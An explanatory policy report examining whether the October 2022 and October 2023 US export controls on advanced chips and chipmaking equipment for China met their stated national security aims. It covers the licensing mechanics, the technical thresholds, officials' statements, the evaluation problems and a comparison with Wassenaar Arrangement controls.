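# Did the 2022 and 2023 US Chip Export Controls Achieve Their National Security Aims?

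## What the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting China's access to the most powerful computing chips and the machines that make them. BIS writes and enforces US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. On October 17, 2023, it revised and widened the October 2022 rule with two more, one for chips and one for chipmaking equipment. BIS gave China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as its reasons. The rules rely on technical thresholds and licensing terms, explained below.

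### How companies make chips

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors, the switches that compute or store data. Engineers lay out the circuit with electronic design automation software. US firms dominate the market for this software and critical parts of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2022 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

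The finished design goes to a fabrication plant, or fab. Some companies run fabs for their own products. Others, known as foundries, make chips to their customers' designs. They include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in Taiwan and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in China. Machines in the fab lay a thin film on a silicon disc called a wafer, print the circuit pattern on it with light, and etch away what lies outside the pattern. They repeat this many times to build up layers. The printing step, lithography, largely determines how fine the circuit can be. The older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print finer lines in a single pass.

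The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them. Packaging means mounting each chip in a casing with connections to the rest of the computer. Advanced packaging puts several chips close together in one casing so that data can move quickly between them.

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, with labels such as 14 nm or 7 nm. The label once gave the size of key features on the chip in nanometers (billionths of a meter). *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, explains that it no longer does. Companies still use smaller numbers to market more powerful chips, but no industry standard governs how they assign recent labels, so two firms' "7 nm" processes can differ.

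Three kinds of chip matter for the rules. Logic chips carry out calculations. They include phone processors and AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is storage that is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI chip to supply it with data.

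### How an export license works

Most goods leave the United States without a license. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. The list gives the reasons for controlling each item, and those reasons determine which destinations require a license. Under end-use controls, an item that could otherwise be exported without a license needs one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for a purpose specified in the regulations. BIS can also notify an individual company in writing that a particular kind of sale requires a license.

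The exporter applies to BIS for a license, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy take part in the review. Each license requirement has a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the agencies expect to grant the license. Under case-by-case review, they have no default. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse the license unless the applicant gives them grounds to approve it.

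Under a presumption of denial, BIS can still approve individual license applications, as it clarified in October 2023, so more goods may be exported than the written rule suggests. The Congressional Research Service describes how BIS used this discretion with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. When BIS first restricted Huawei in 2019, it applied a broad presumption of denial. In 2020 it changed the guidance to allow case-by-case licenses for fourth-generation (4G) mobile technology, among other things, and the restrictions then applied mainly to 5G.

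The restrictions on Huawei worked through the Entity List, which names foreign organizations rather than goods. According to the October 2022 rule (BIS, 2022), BIS may list an organization when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters then need a license for sales to it that would not otherwise require one. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

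US controls still apply to American goods after they leave the country. They also cover foreign-made goods if the share of controlled American content exceeds the *de minimis* threshold, usually between 10 and 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule goes further by also covering items based on how they were made. Suppose a Chinese firm designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip never enters the United States and may contain no American parts. But if TSMC makes it with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology, US law treats the chip as a controlled item, and TSMC needs a BIS license to send it to China.

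BIS had used this type of control against Huawei in 2020. The October 2022 rule added versions for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China, plus one for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers, the chip developer Phytium, the surveillance-camera maker Dahua and the AI company SenseTime. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, where more conventional controls would not effectively limit the US contribution.

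### The October 2022 rule

The rule has four main parts.

**Chips.** BIS added high-performance computing chips, and computers and components containing them, to the Commerce Control List. Selling them to China now required a license, with a presumption of denial in most cases. The control covered any chip that exceeded set performance limits, regardless of the buyer or intended use. BIS forecast that the whole rule would generate 1,700 additional license applications a year, about 1,600 of them from this part.

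**Supercomputer uses.** Exporters also needed a license for specified items they knew would be used in a supercomputer in China, or to design, operate, maintain or repair one. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. No license exception applied, so even a replacement part that could normally go to China without an individual license needed one if it was for such a machine.

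**Chipmaking equipment.** This part worked in two ways. BIS listed certain advanced manufacturing tools and required a license to send them to China. It also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help develop or make chips at a Chinese fab above a given level of technology. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release that accompanied the rule, gives the thresholds for such fabs:

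- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm, or below;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

In a planar transistor, current runs through a flat channel. Non-planar designs raise the channel into a fin (FinFET) or surround it with the gate that switches it (GAAFET), which gives better control of the current at small sizes. Including the transistor's shape ties the logic threshold to a physical feature, which the node label alone would not do. Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next in the memory's repeating pattern, so a smaller figure means denser memory. NAND makers add capacity mainly by stacking storage cells vertically, so the NAND threshold is set in layers.

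Licensing policy also depended on who owned the fab. Applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs above the thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case on fabs in China owned by multinationals such as the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The rule separately required licenses for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, so it covered Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers.

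**Support by US persons.** American citizens, residents and companies needed a license to help develop or make chips above the thresholds in China, even where the goods involved were outside US jurisdiction. The restriction covered shipping such goods, arranging their shipment and servicing them. An American engineer who maintained a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese fab would need a license, although the machine itself might not. Earlier restrictions generally applied only when people knew they were contributing to a prohibited military use, but this one applied even when they could not tell what the chips were for.

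The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the restriction on US persons on October 12, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on October 21. The public could comment only afterward. *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says this was to prevent stockpiling. Until April 7, 2023, BIS let companies from outside China and other countries of concern continue assembling and testing the newly controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

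Under the rules, most Chinese buyers could still legally buy chips below the performance limits and most equipment for making older generations of chips.

### The October 2023 rules

The chip rule of October 2023 replaced the earlier performance test, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the test's threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the license requirement for advanced chips from China and Macau to a much larger group of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. License applications had a presumption of approval for most of the added destinations and a presumption of denial for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The terms also depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm could not get the easier terms by taking delivery at a subsidiary in a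 third country.

The companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking tool to the list and extended the equipment controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo. It gave the fab thresholds a formal name, "advanced-node integrated circuits." It also cut the *de minimis* threshold to zero for certain advanced lithography machines, so any controlled American content could bring a foreign-made machine under US rules. The Congressional Research Service describes this change as an effort to reach ASML's advanced machines.

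Both 2023 rules took effect on November 17, 2023, a month after their release. BIS had defended the immediate start in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment. In 2023, it accepted a short delay for most provisions so that companies could prepare.

### Chronology

The rules of 2022 and 2023 came in the middle of a longer series of measures, some of them by other governments.

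| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List. Under US pressure, the Dutch government blocks the sale of ASML's EUV machines to China. |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign firms make for Huawei. |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List. The licensing terms restrict technology for nodes of 10 nm and below and allow case-by-case review for other technology. |
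| October 2022 | BIS releases the October 2022 rule. It extends the controls to Macau in January 2023. |
| 2023–2024 | Japan requires licenses for 23 types of technology. The Netherlands requires them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. |
| October 2023 | BIS releases the October 2023 rules. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, widens the foreign direct product rule and lists 140 more organizations. |
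| January–May 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, then announces that it will rescind it before companies have to comply. |
| April–August 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20 chip, at first refuses one, then approves sales to China. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. |
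| November 2026 | BIS restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It adds license requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased license review only for exports from the United States, on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that the November 2026 rule tightened controls again from November 19.

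This sequence makes it hard to isolate the effect of the October 2022 and October 2023 rules. A Chinese memory maker that struggled in 2025 was subject to both rules, the December 2024 additions, and Japanese and Dutch export restrictions. Chips that BIS licensed for China in 2026 reflect a change in American policy, so their arrival would not show that the earlier limits had failed. SMIC had been without EUV machines since 2019 and under special licensing terms since 2020, so any trouble it later had at 7 nm or below cannot be due entirely to the October 2022 rule. The starting date is unclear even for AI chips, because BIS had restricted sales of specific models through orders to individual companies in the months before the rule.

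## What the US government said the rules were for

BIS explained its reasons at the start of the October 2022 rule and repeated most of them a year later. White House and Commerce Department officials described the purpose in speeches and interviews, sometimes in different terms. Some aims concern China's armed forces and police and others concern Chinese industry as a whole, so the rules could achieve one aim without achieving another.

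### The reasons in the rules

In the October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using them in autonomous military systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS was also concerned that China was using AI tools to monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights."

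BIS gave limited evidence for these statements, most of it from earlier Entity List decisions. The rule singled out 28 Chinese organizations. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers suspected of having a role in nuclear weapons work. It added five more in 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, and another seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programs. BIS also cited a US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years. This evidence supports a link between Chinese supercomputing and weapons research, but it does not show how much the newest chips contributed to any weapon.

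BIS went further on manufacturing, writing that the ability to produce these advanced chips within China "would be contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." That statement covers a Chinese-made phone processor as much as a chip for a missile. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS wrote more narrowly that it intended to limit China's access to chips and chipmaking capability "for uses that are contrary to" US interests. The rule can therefore be read as targeting either harmful uses or the capability itself. The controls fit the second, broader reading because the license requirement for advanced chips applies to every buyer in China.

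BIS wrote of "restricting" and "limiting" China's access. In its press release of October 7, 2022, it described the purpose as restricting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips. It did not promise to stop all purchases or production, which also matters for judging success.

BIS repeated these aims in the October 2023 rules and added that it had tried to limit the controls' side effects. In the equipment rule, it wrote that the 2022 controls had met their objectives while "interfering with commercial trade no more than necessary." In the chip rule, it wrote that it had also tried not to undercut US technology leadership. It cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which it operates, in which Congress treated leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing as part of national security.

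The 2023 rules also put more weight on AI, which BIS had treated in 2022 mainly as one of several uses of advanced computing. BIS now singled out chips that could train "frontier" models, meaning the most capable AI models of the time, and named possible military uses such as target recognition, unmanned combat systems, hypersonic guidance and cyberattacks. In the equipment rule, BIS also said that China aimed to field a military by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan. If that date matters, delaying China by two or three years could be valuable even if it later caught up.

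### Why the rules cover the whole country

The United States already controlled sales to the Chinese military. Kendler (2023), then the BIS official in charge of export administration, described the existing rules to a House subcommittee. Exporters needed a license for many commercial goods if the buyer or the use was military, and for any goods under US jurisdiction that they knew would go to Chinese military intelligence or to certain weapons programs. Such controls work only if the exporter can find out who will use the goods and for what.

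In the October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for prohibited uses, and so weakens controls that depend on the exporter's knowledge. Under that policy, civilian firms and the armed forces share technology. Kendler added that the Chinese government can demand information and help from companies that have little choice but to agree. On this view, even an honest buyer cannot guarantee that a chip will stay in civilian hands. BIS therefore controlled the processors themselves, since the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system.

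The argument gives a good reason to distrust a buyer's assurances, but it does not establish how often civilian firms pass chips or computing time to the military, or how many chips the military needs. If a weapons laboratory needs only a few hundred processors, it may be able to get them despite a ban that leaves commercial AI companies badly short. The country-wide approach would then mostly hurt civilians and do little to the military. If the military instead depends on large AI models that commercial companies train, restricting those companies would serve the rules' purpose much better.

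BIS treated some buyers in China as less risky than others. It reviewed applications from foreign-owned fabs case by case, and in 2023 it exempted some chips for consumer products. When companies complained in public comments that the 2022 rule was too broad, BIS replied that it had taken a "scalpel approach," using the narrowest restrictions that would slow military modernization. The rules are fairly narrow in the technology they cover, since they don't restrict most chips, but very broad in the customers they cover.

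Under this reasoning, BIS did not need to show that a particular shipment would reach China's military before restricting it. An advanced chip in a commercial Chinese data center therefore counts as a failure of the policy of denial, even if the military never benefits from it.

### Sullivan's speech

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS released the first rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan described a broader goal in remarks that the White House published. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but that this no longer suited the strategic environment. In foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

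Under a sliding scale, export limits loosen as technology advances. Suppose American companies are making the sixth generation of a chip and the government wants to stay two generations ahead. It can permit exports of the fourth generation, then of the fifth once the seventh arrives. A government that wants the largest possible lead instead keeps its limits fixed while American products improve, so the gap between what China can buy and what the United States has should widen each year.

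Keeping the largest possible lead is a different goal from denying chips to the military. Denial concerns who uses a chip and for what, so it could succeed even if Chinese phone makers and internet companies had the best processors in the world. Those same processors would count against the lead, which concerns a country's whole industry. The United States could also achieve its lead but fail at denial if China's chip industry fell five years behind while smugglers supplied its army with the small number of advanced chips it wanted.

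*The Illusion of Controls*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs (2023) three months after the rule, described the change similarly. It said the United States had previously blocked technology that was designed or likely to be for military use, along with transfers that would weaken the American advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications. The essay argued that Sullivan's goal in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses in advanced chips and supercomputing. US policy thus already included keeping a lead before 2022, but the government then changed how large a lead it sought and how much civilian activity it would restrict to get it.

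Sullivan also mentioned a third possible use of export controls, which goes beyond keeping a particular technology out of a rival's hands. He said robust and lasting controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually weaken them on the battlefield. His example was the restrictions the United States and its allies placed on technology exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

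Sullivan's speech has no legal force, and BIS did not repeat his phrase about the largest possible lead when it gave its reasons for the October 2022 rule. But BIS told GAO that his remarks were a preview of the rule. A fair assessment of the policy would therefore consider Sullivan's goal as well as the narrower military aims in the regulations, without treating his goal as the official test that BIS set.

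### How officials later described success

On a visit to Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States did not seek to "hold China's economy back" (Fortune, 2023). When BIS released the October 2023 rules, she said that the goal of the controls had always been to limit access to chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" (Axios, *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China*, 2023).

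By December 2023 the language was stronger. Martin (2023) reported in *'We cannot let China get these chips'* that Raimondo was asking for more money to enforce the controls. Later that month, she said in an interview that the aim was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models." According to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024), the remark brought the industry's confusion about the goal to its peak. Stopping frontier models is a very different standard from limiting access to chips, because the controls could limit access exactly as planned and still fail to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on a small number of inferior chips.

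BIS denied that anything had changed. That same month, Kendler testified that the 2023 rules served the "original policy objective" of protecting the United States and its allies from the risks of military-civil fusion. Kendler also claimed early results, saying that SMIC had removed 14 nm manufacturing from the services on its website and that the Chinese lithography company SMEE had made no major advance beyond 90 nm equipment. Neither is strong evidence that the controls were working, because a company can stop advertising a process and go on using it, and SMEE was already generations behind. Kendler attributed only part of SMEE's difficulty to foreign restrictions, and those included its addition to the Entity List in December 2022, a separate measure from the chip controls.

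A year later Raimondo sounded much less confident. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal, adding that the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). She had also compared the controls to "speed bumps" (Van Gerven, 2025, *US Commerce Secretary*). She was promoting the CHIPS Act, her department's main spending program, at the time, which may explain some of the contrast. But if the aim was to slow China rather than stop it, as the speed bump comparison implies, the controls could succeed while China continued to advance.

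Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rules, described much the same aim in *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, a Wire China interview about three and a half years after the first rule. He said the purpose was to slow China's development of AI for military use. BIS had not expected a huge gap in AI, but wanted "to sustain as big a gap as we could." He thought the controls had slowed China and were still working, because Chinese companies had to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, which took more money and power. He also expected the effect to fade, and saw no point in a control once China could make an equally good product.

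Estevez has an obvious interest in judging the controls a success, and officials who speak afterward can choose a standard that the results will meet. Still, the 2022 text refers to limits and restrictions, so slowing China is a fair reading of its aim. That aim is harder to reconcile with Raimondo's December 2023 statement about stopping frontier models.

### Five aims and how to measure them

These texts and statements contain five aims that evidence can test.

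1. Deny China advanced chips. The measure is the number and performance of such chips that Chinese users obtain by any route, compared with what they would otherwise have bought.
2. Prevent advanced manufacturing in China. The measure is how many chips Chinese-owned fabs make above the thresholds in the October 2022 rule, at what cost, and how far they still depend on foreign machines.
3. Limit Chinese AI and supercomputing. The measure is the computing power available to Chinese developers, along with the time by which their best AI models and supercomputers trail American ones.
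4. Hinder military modernization and surveillance. The measure is whether China's armed forces, weapons laboratories and police gained a capability later, or in a weaker form, because they lacked chips.
5. Preserve US technological leadership. The measure is the gap between the best American and Chinese technology, together with the sales, research spending and market share of American companies.

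License statistics are a poor guide to aim 1. In 2022, BIS and other agencies reviewed 5,064 applications for exports to China and denied or returned about 26 percent of them, according to Kendler. But companies often do not apply when they expect a refusal, so the figures leave out sales that the rules deterred. They also leave out chips that need no license. CSIS (2025) judged that the October 2022 controls "did not achieve all of their intended goals" because Nvidia and other designers went on supplying slightly slower chips that complied with the rules. BIS itself found these chips nearly as useful for training AI.

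A single advanced chip from a Chinese fab proves little about aim 2. SMIC was already offering 14 nm manufacturing before the rules, so "prevent" cannot mean keeping China from ever reaching that level. Volume, cost and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) matter more. A fab that produces a few thousand working chips at great expense may meet the needs of a weapons program but be unable to supply an AI industry.

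The performance of Chinese AI models is only an indirect measure of whether aim 3 was met, because better algorithms, skilled engineers and good data can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a Chinese model performs well, its developers may have had plenty of computing power or may have used a small amount efficiently. Evidence about their computing power is closer to what the rules restrict.

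Aim 4 is the hardest to test, because governments keep most of the relevant facts secret. Purchasing notices and research papers can show that a military organization wanted or used a certain chip, but they seldom show whether lacking the chip would have delayed a weapon. If a surveillance camera network runs adequately on chips below the thresholds, the rules will not affect it, however well BIS enforces them.

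In the 2023 rules, BIS treated Aim 5 as a limit on the controls, meaning that they should not damage American companies. Sullivan treated the size of the US lead as a goal in itself. These two goals can conflict, since lost sales in China leave American companies with less money for research, while more sales give Chinese developers better chips. The Congressional Research Service also lists sustaining US leadership among the purposes of US chip policy since 2018.

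The main justification for the rules was military, and denying chips and manufacturing equipment was a means to that end. Success on aims 1, 2 and 3 therefore makes success on aim 4 more likely but cannot prove it.

### What would have happened without the rules

None of these measures is enough on its own to establish what the rules caused. That requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, economists' term for what would have happened without the rules. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and their conclusion about whether the rules worked can depend on the estimate.

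Some critics argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips sooner. Estevez rejected this. He pointed to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, and said China would have worked toward self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. The Congressional Research Service dates the ambition to 2014, when the Chinese government adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. These plans show that the effort began before the controls, but not how quickly it would have progressed without them, or whether Chinese companies would have bought so many domestic chips if they could have kept buying better American ones.

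A single purchase can count against one aim and in favor of another. Suppose a Chinese company buys 100,000 Huawei AI chips because it cannot buy Nvidia's. Huawei gains revenue and experience, which counts against aim 2. But if the company would otherwise have bought 100,000 faster chips from Nvidia, it now has less computing power, which counts in favor of aim 3. Huawei's sales figures alone are therefore not enough to judge whether the rules helped or hurt.

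Comparing China before and after October 2022 cannot isolate the rules' effect, because other restrictions overlapped with them, as the chronology above shows. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and global demand for AI chips then rose. Chinese purchases could therefore grow even if the rules blocked many of them. Comparing heavily affected companies with similar, less affected ones can remove some of these influences. This works less well for aim 4, because the outcomes are secret and there is only one Chinese military to study.

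### Official evaluations

Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney asked GAO to study how effective the rules were, including their effects on American companies and on cooperation with allies, according to *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

GAO's review, delivered to the two senators in December 2024, covers how BIS developed and implemented the rules and how companies tried to comply. GAO analyzed 145 public comments and interviewed officials from seven departments, four chip companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. Companies told GAO that the rules were complex and unclear and cost them business. The review is useful evidence about the burden on American companies, which bears on aim 5, but it does not show whether the rules succeeded or failed in China, because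 GAO "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General has also examined BIS's work on military-civil fusion. Its *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) found that licensing reduced the risk, but that BIS should do more to keep technology from reaching China's military without authorization. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had checked shipments to China and Hong Kong on time and held violators to account. Both reports concern how well BIS administered the rules, which it could do well even if the rules had little effect on Chinese capabilities.

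BIS does assess the controls itself. In the October 2023 chip rule, it wrote that it had "continued to study and assess" the effectiveness of the earlier controls, and its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) mentions an analysis of their effect on national security. Kendler testified that the agency uses classified reporting for such work. BIS has published some of its conclusions, such as the finding about slower chips, but as of December 2026 it appears not to have published an evaluation with the data and methods outsiders would need to check it. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked the Commerce Department for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the controls were protecting national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce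 Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025).

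## The objection that existing Wassenaar controls were enough

When BIS released the October 2022 rule, the United States already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group whose members control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Some commenters on the rule argued that the group's existing lists were enough to meet BIS's aims. If so, the new American controls imposed costs for little gain in security. The lists are public, so anyone can check which machines and chips they covered.

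### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, which each state then controls under its own law. It began in 1996 as the successor to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with communist countries during the Cold War.

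The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* names the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies dominate chipmaking equipment, as members. It also names Russia, a member from the start, but not China or Taiwan. China therefore has no vote on the control lists, and members can refuse to sell it anything on them. Russia can block any addition to the lists because members take all decisions by consensus.

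Putting an item on the Wassenaar control list does not ban its export. The arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), leaves each member to decide whether to approve a sale. A member may license the same kind of sale that another has refused. If the refusal came within the past three years, the approving member only has to notify the others within 60 days. The document also says that the arrangement will not be directed against any state or impede genuine civilian trade.

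ASML's EUV machines show how much Wassenaar controls depend on national decisions. The machines were on the Wassenaar list, but they stayed out of China because the Dutch government blocked their sale in 2019. The listing gave the government grounds to require a license but left it free to grant one.

These terms poorly suit BIS's 2022 aim of keeping advanced chips and tools from both civilian and military buyers in a single country, China. A member could follow every Wassenaar rule and still license advanced equipment to a commercial Chinese fab.

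### The comments and BIS's replies

BIS received 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule. In its October 2023 equipment rule, BIS summarized the comments about chipmaking under 63 topics and responded to each topic. It did not name the commenters, so the summary does not show which of them stood to lose sales in China.

The rule's breadth surprised many commenters, and some of them argued that Wassenaar controls were sufficient. BIS cited military-civil fusion and its "scalpel approach" in reply, and said it had signaled further controls in speeches during 2022. It conceded that no multilateral group yet controlled the equipment in question, but wrote that urgent security concerns justified control "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement." BIS thus explained why it wanted tighter controls on China, but not what the existing lists had missed.

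A second group of commenters objected that the United States had acted alone. They pointed out that Congress had stated a preference for multilateral controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One argued that the new equipment entry extended an existing one for China only, and that BIS should have obtained Wassenaar's approval before the new entry took effect. BIS answered that the act allows the United States to move first when national security requires it, and that it was still seeking multilateral agreement. In 2023 BIS moved the new equipment controls into the existing entries, partly because it expected the controls to become multilateral.

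Many commenters shared BIS's objectives but expected the controls to fail because foreign companies would "design out" American products. Suppose a Japanese toolmaker's machine falls under US rules because it contains an American valve. If the toolmaker switches to a valve made elsewhere, the machine may no longer be covered. The American supplier then loses a customer, and the Chinese fab still gets the machine.

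BIS responded by easing some of the terms. It adopted a presumption of approval where a foreign-made item outside US control could do the same job, and it let toolmakers from the United States and allied countries keep buying less sensitive parts made in China until the end of 2025. The presumption of approval limits the damage to American suppliers, but by adopting it BIS also conceded that the control cannot keep an item from China if someone else will sell an equivalent.

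BIS also accepted several complaints that its controls were too broad. One commenter noted that a control on machines for depositing thin cobalt layers also covered tools that fabs had used at 65 nm for more than a decade, and BIS dropped the control. Another said that chipmakers had used tungsten deposition equipment at 90 nm and above for over twenty years, and BIS narrowed that entry. BIS also agreed that its restriction on supplying Chinese toolmakers was "overbroad," and removed from it everyday goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. The description of the controls as a scalpel was meant to defend the 2022 rules, but because of these changes it fits the 2023 rules better.

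Some commenters wanted looser rules, but one asked for much stricter controls, warning that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to makers of military products. BIS acknowledged the concern but replied that such transfers already needed its authorization and that equipment suppliers usually have staff on site.

The critics claimed that the old lists were sufficient, that controls imposed by one country would leak, and that the United States could have won international agreement first. These claims are separate, so the second could be true even if the first was false.

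### What the 2022 lists covered

**Lithography.** The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), dated December 1, 2022, covers a lithography machine of the standard type in two cases. One is that its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, as EUV light does. The other is that it can print features of 45 nm or less, according to this formula:

*minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture*

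Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone prints finer detail. Immersion machines increase the aperture by putting water between the lens and the wafer. K stands for everything else that affects sharpness, such as the mask, the light-sensitive coating and the angle of illumination. Setting K lower means assuming that the fab gets finer detail from the same lens. The Wassenaar list sets K at 0.35. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) shows that the EU's list used the same limit and K in January 2022, so both were in use well before the October 2022 rule.

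Take a DUV immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, a typical figure for advanced models:

- With K at 0.35, 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 gives about 50 nm. The machine falls outside the 45 nm limit.
- With K at 0.25, 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 gives about 36 nm. The same machine falls inside it.

BIS made this change in October 2023, keeping the 45 nm limit and lowering K to 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. Under the old value, a 193 nm machine needed an aperture above 1.5 to be covered. Water immersion cannot reach that, because the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid, which is about 1.44 for water at this wavelength. The Wassenaar limit therefore covered no 193 nm water-immersion machines. The new value lowers the cutoff to an aperture of about 1.07, which covers most immersion machines but not older "dry" ones, whose aperture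 cannot exceed 1.

A machine that prints 50 nm features can be used in a 14 nm or 7 nm process, partly because these node labels are not measurements of feature size. A fab can also split a dense pattern among several exposures, printing some of the lines in one pass and the rest between them in the next. One commenter told BIS that such techniques let equipment intended for larger features produce smaller ones. TSMC's first 7 nm process used DUV immersion machines in this way.

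Multiple exposures work only if each pattern aligns accurately with the one before, so BIS added a test of overlay, the error in that alignment. One tier of its control covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and another covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. This leaves out immersion machines too imprecise for multiple exposures.

BIS was slow to close the gap itself. The only tools it added to its list in October 2022 were for depositing metals, and it left the lithography entry unchanged for another year. During that year, US restrictions on immersion machines depended on the buyer and on whether American parts or staff were involved.

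Wassenaar once controlled some of the tools that etch wafers and deposit films on them. The December 2022 list marks the deposition entry "Not used since 2011" and the etching entry "Not used since 2015." According to BIS, members removed the etching controls because countries outside the arrangement had begun to supply the equipment, and the deposition controls because of foreign availability and technical progress. BIS argued in 2023 that the newest etching tools, which work with atomic precision, came only from member states. If so, the reason for removing the etching controls no longer applied to the most advanced tools.

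The lists did cover some of the most advanced chip technology, including EUV machines, blank masks for EUV lithography, software for working out the patterns on those masks, and software for designing chips with GAAFET transistors. These controls would have hindered a Chinese company trying to match TSMC's latest process, but they would have done much less to stop one from producing at 14 nm or 7 nm, where BIS had set its threshold.

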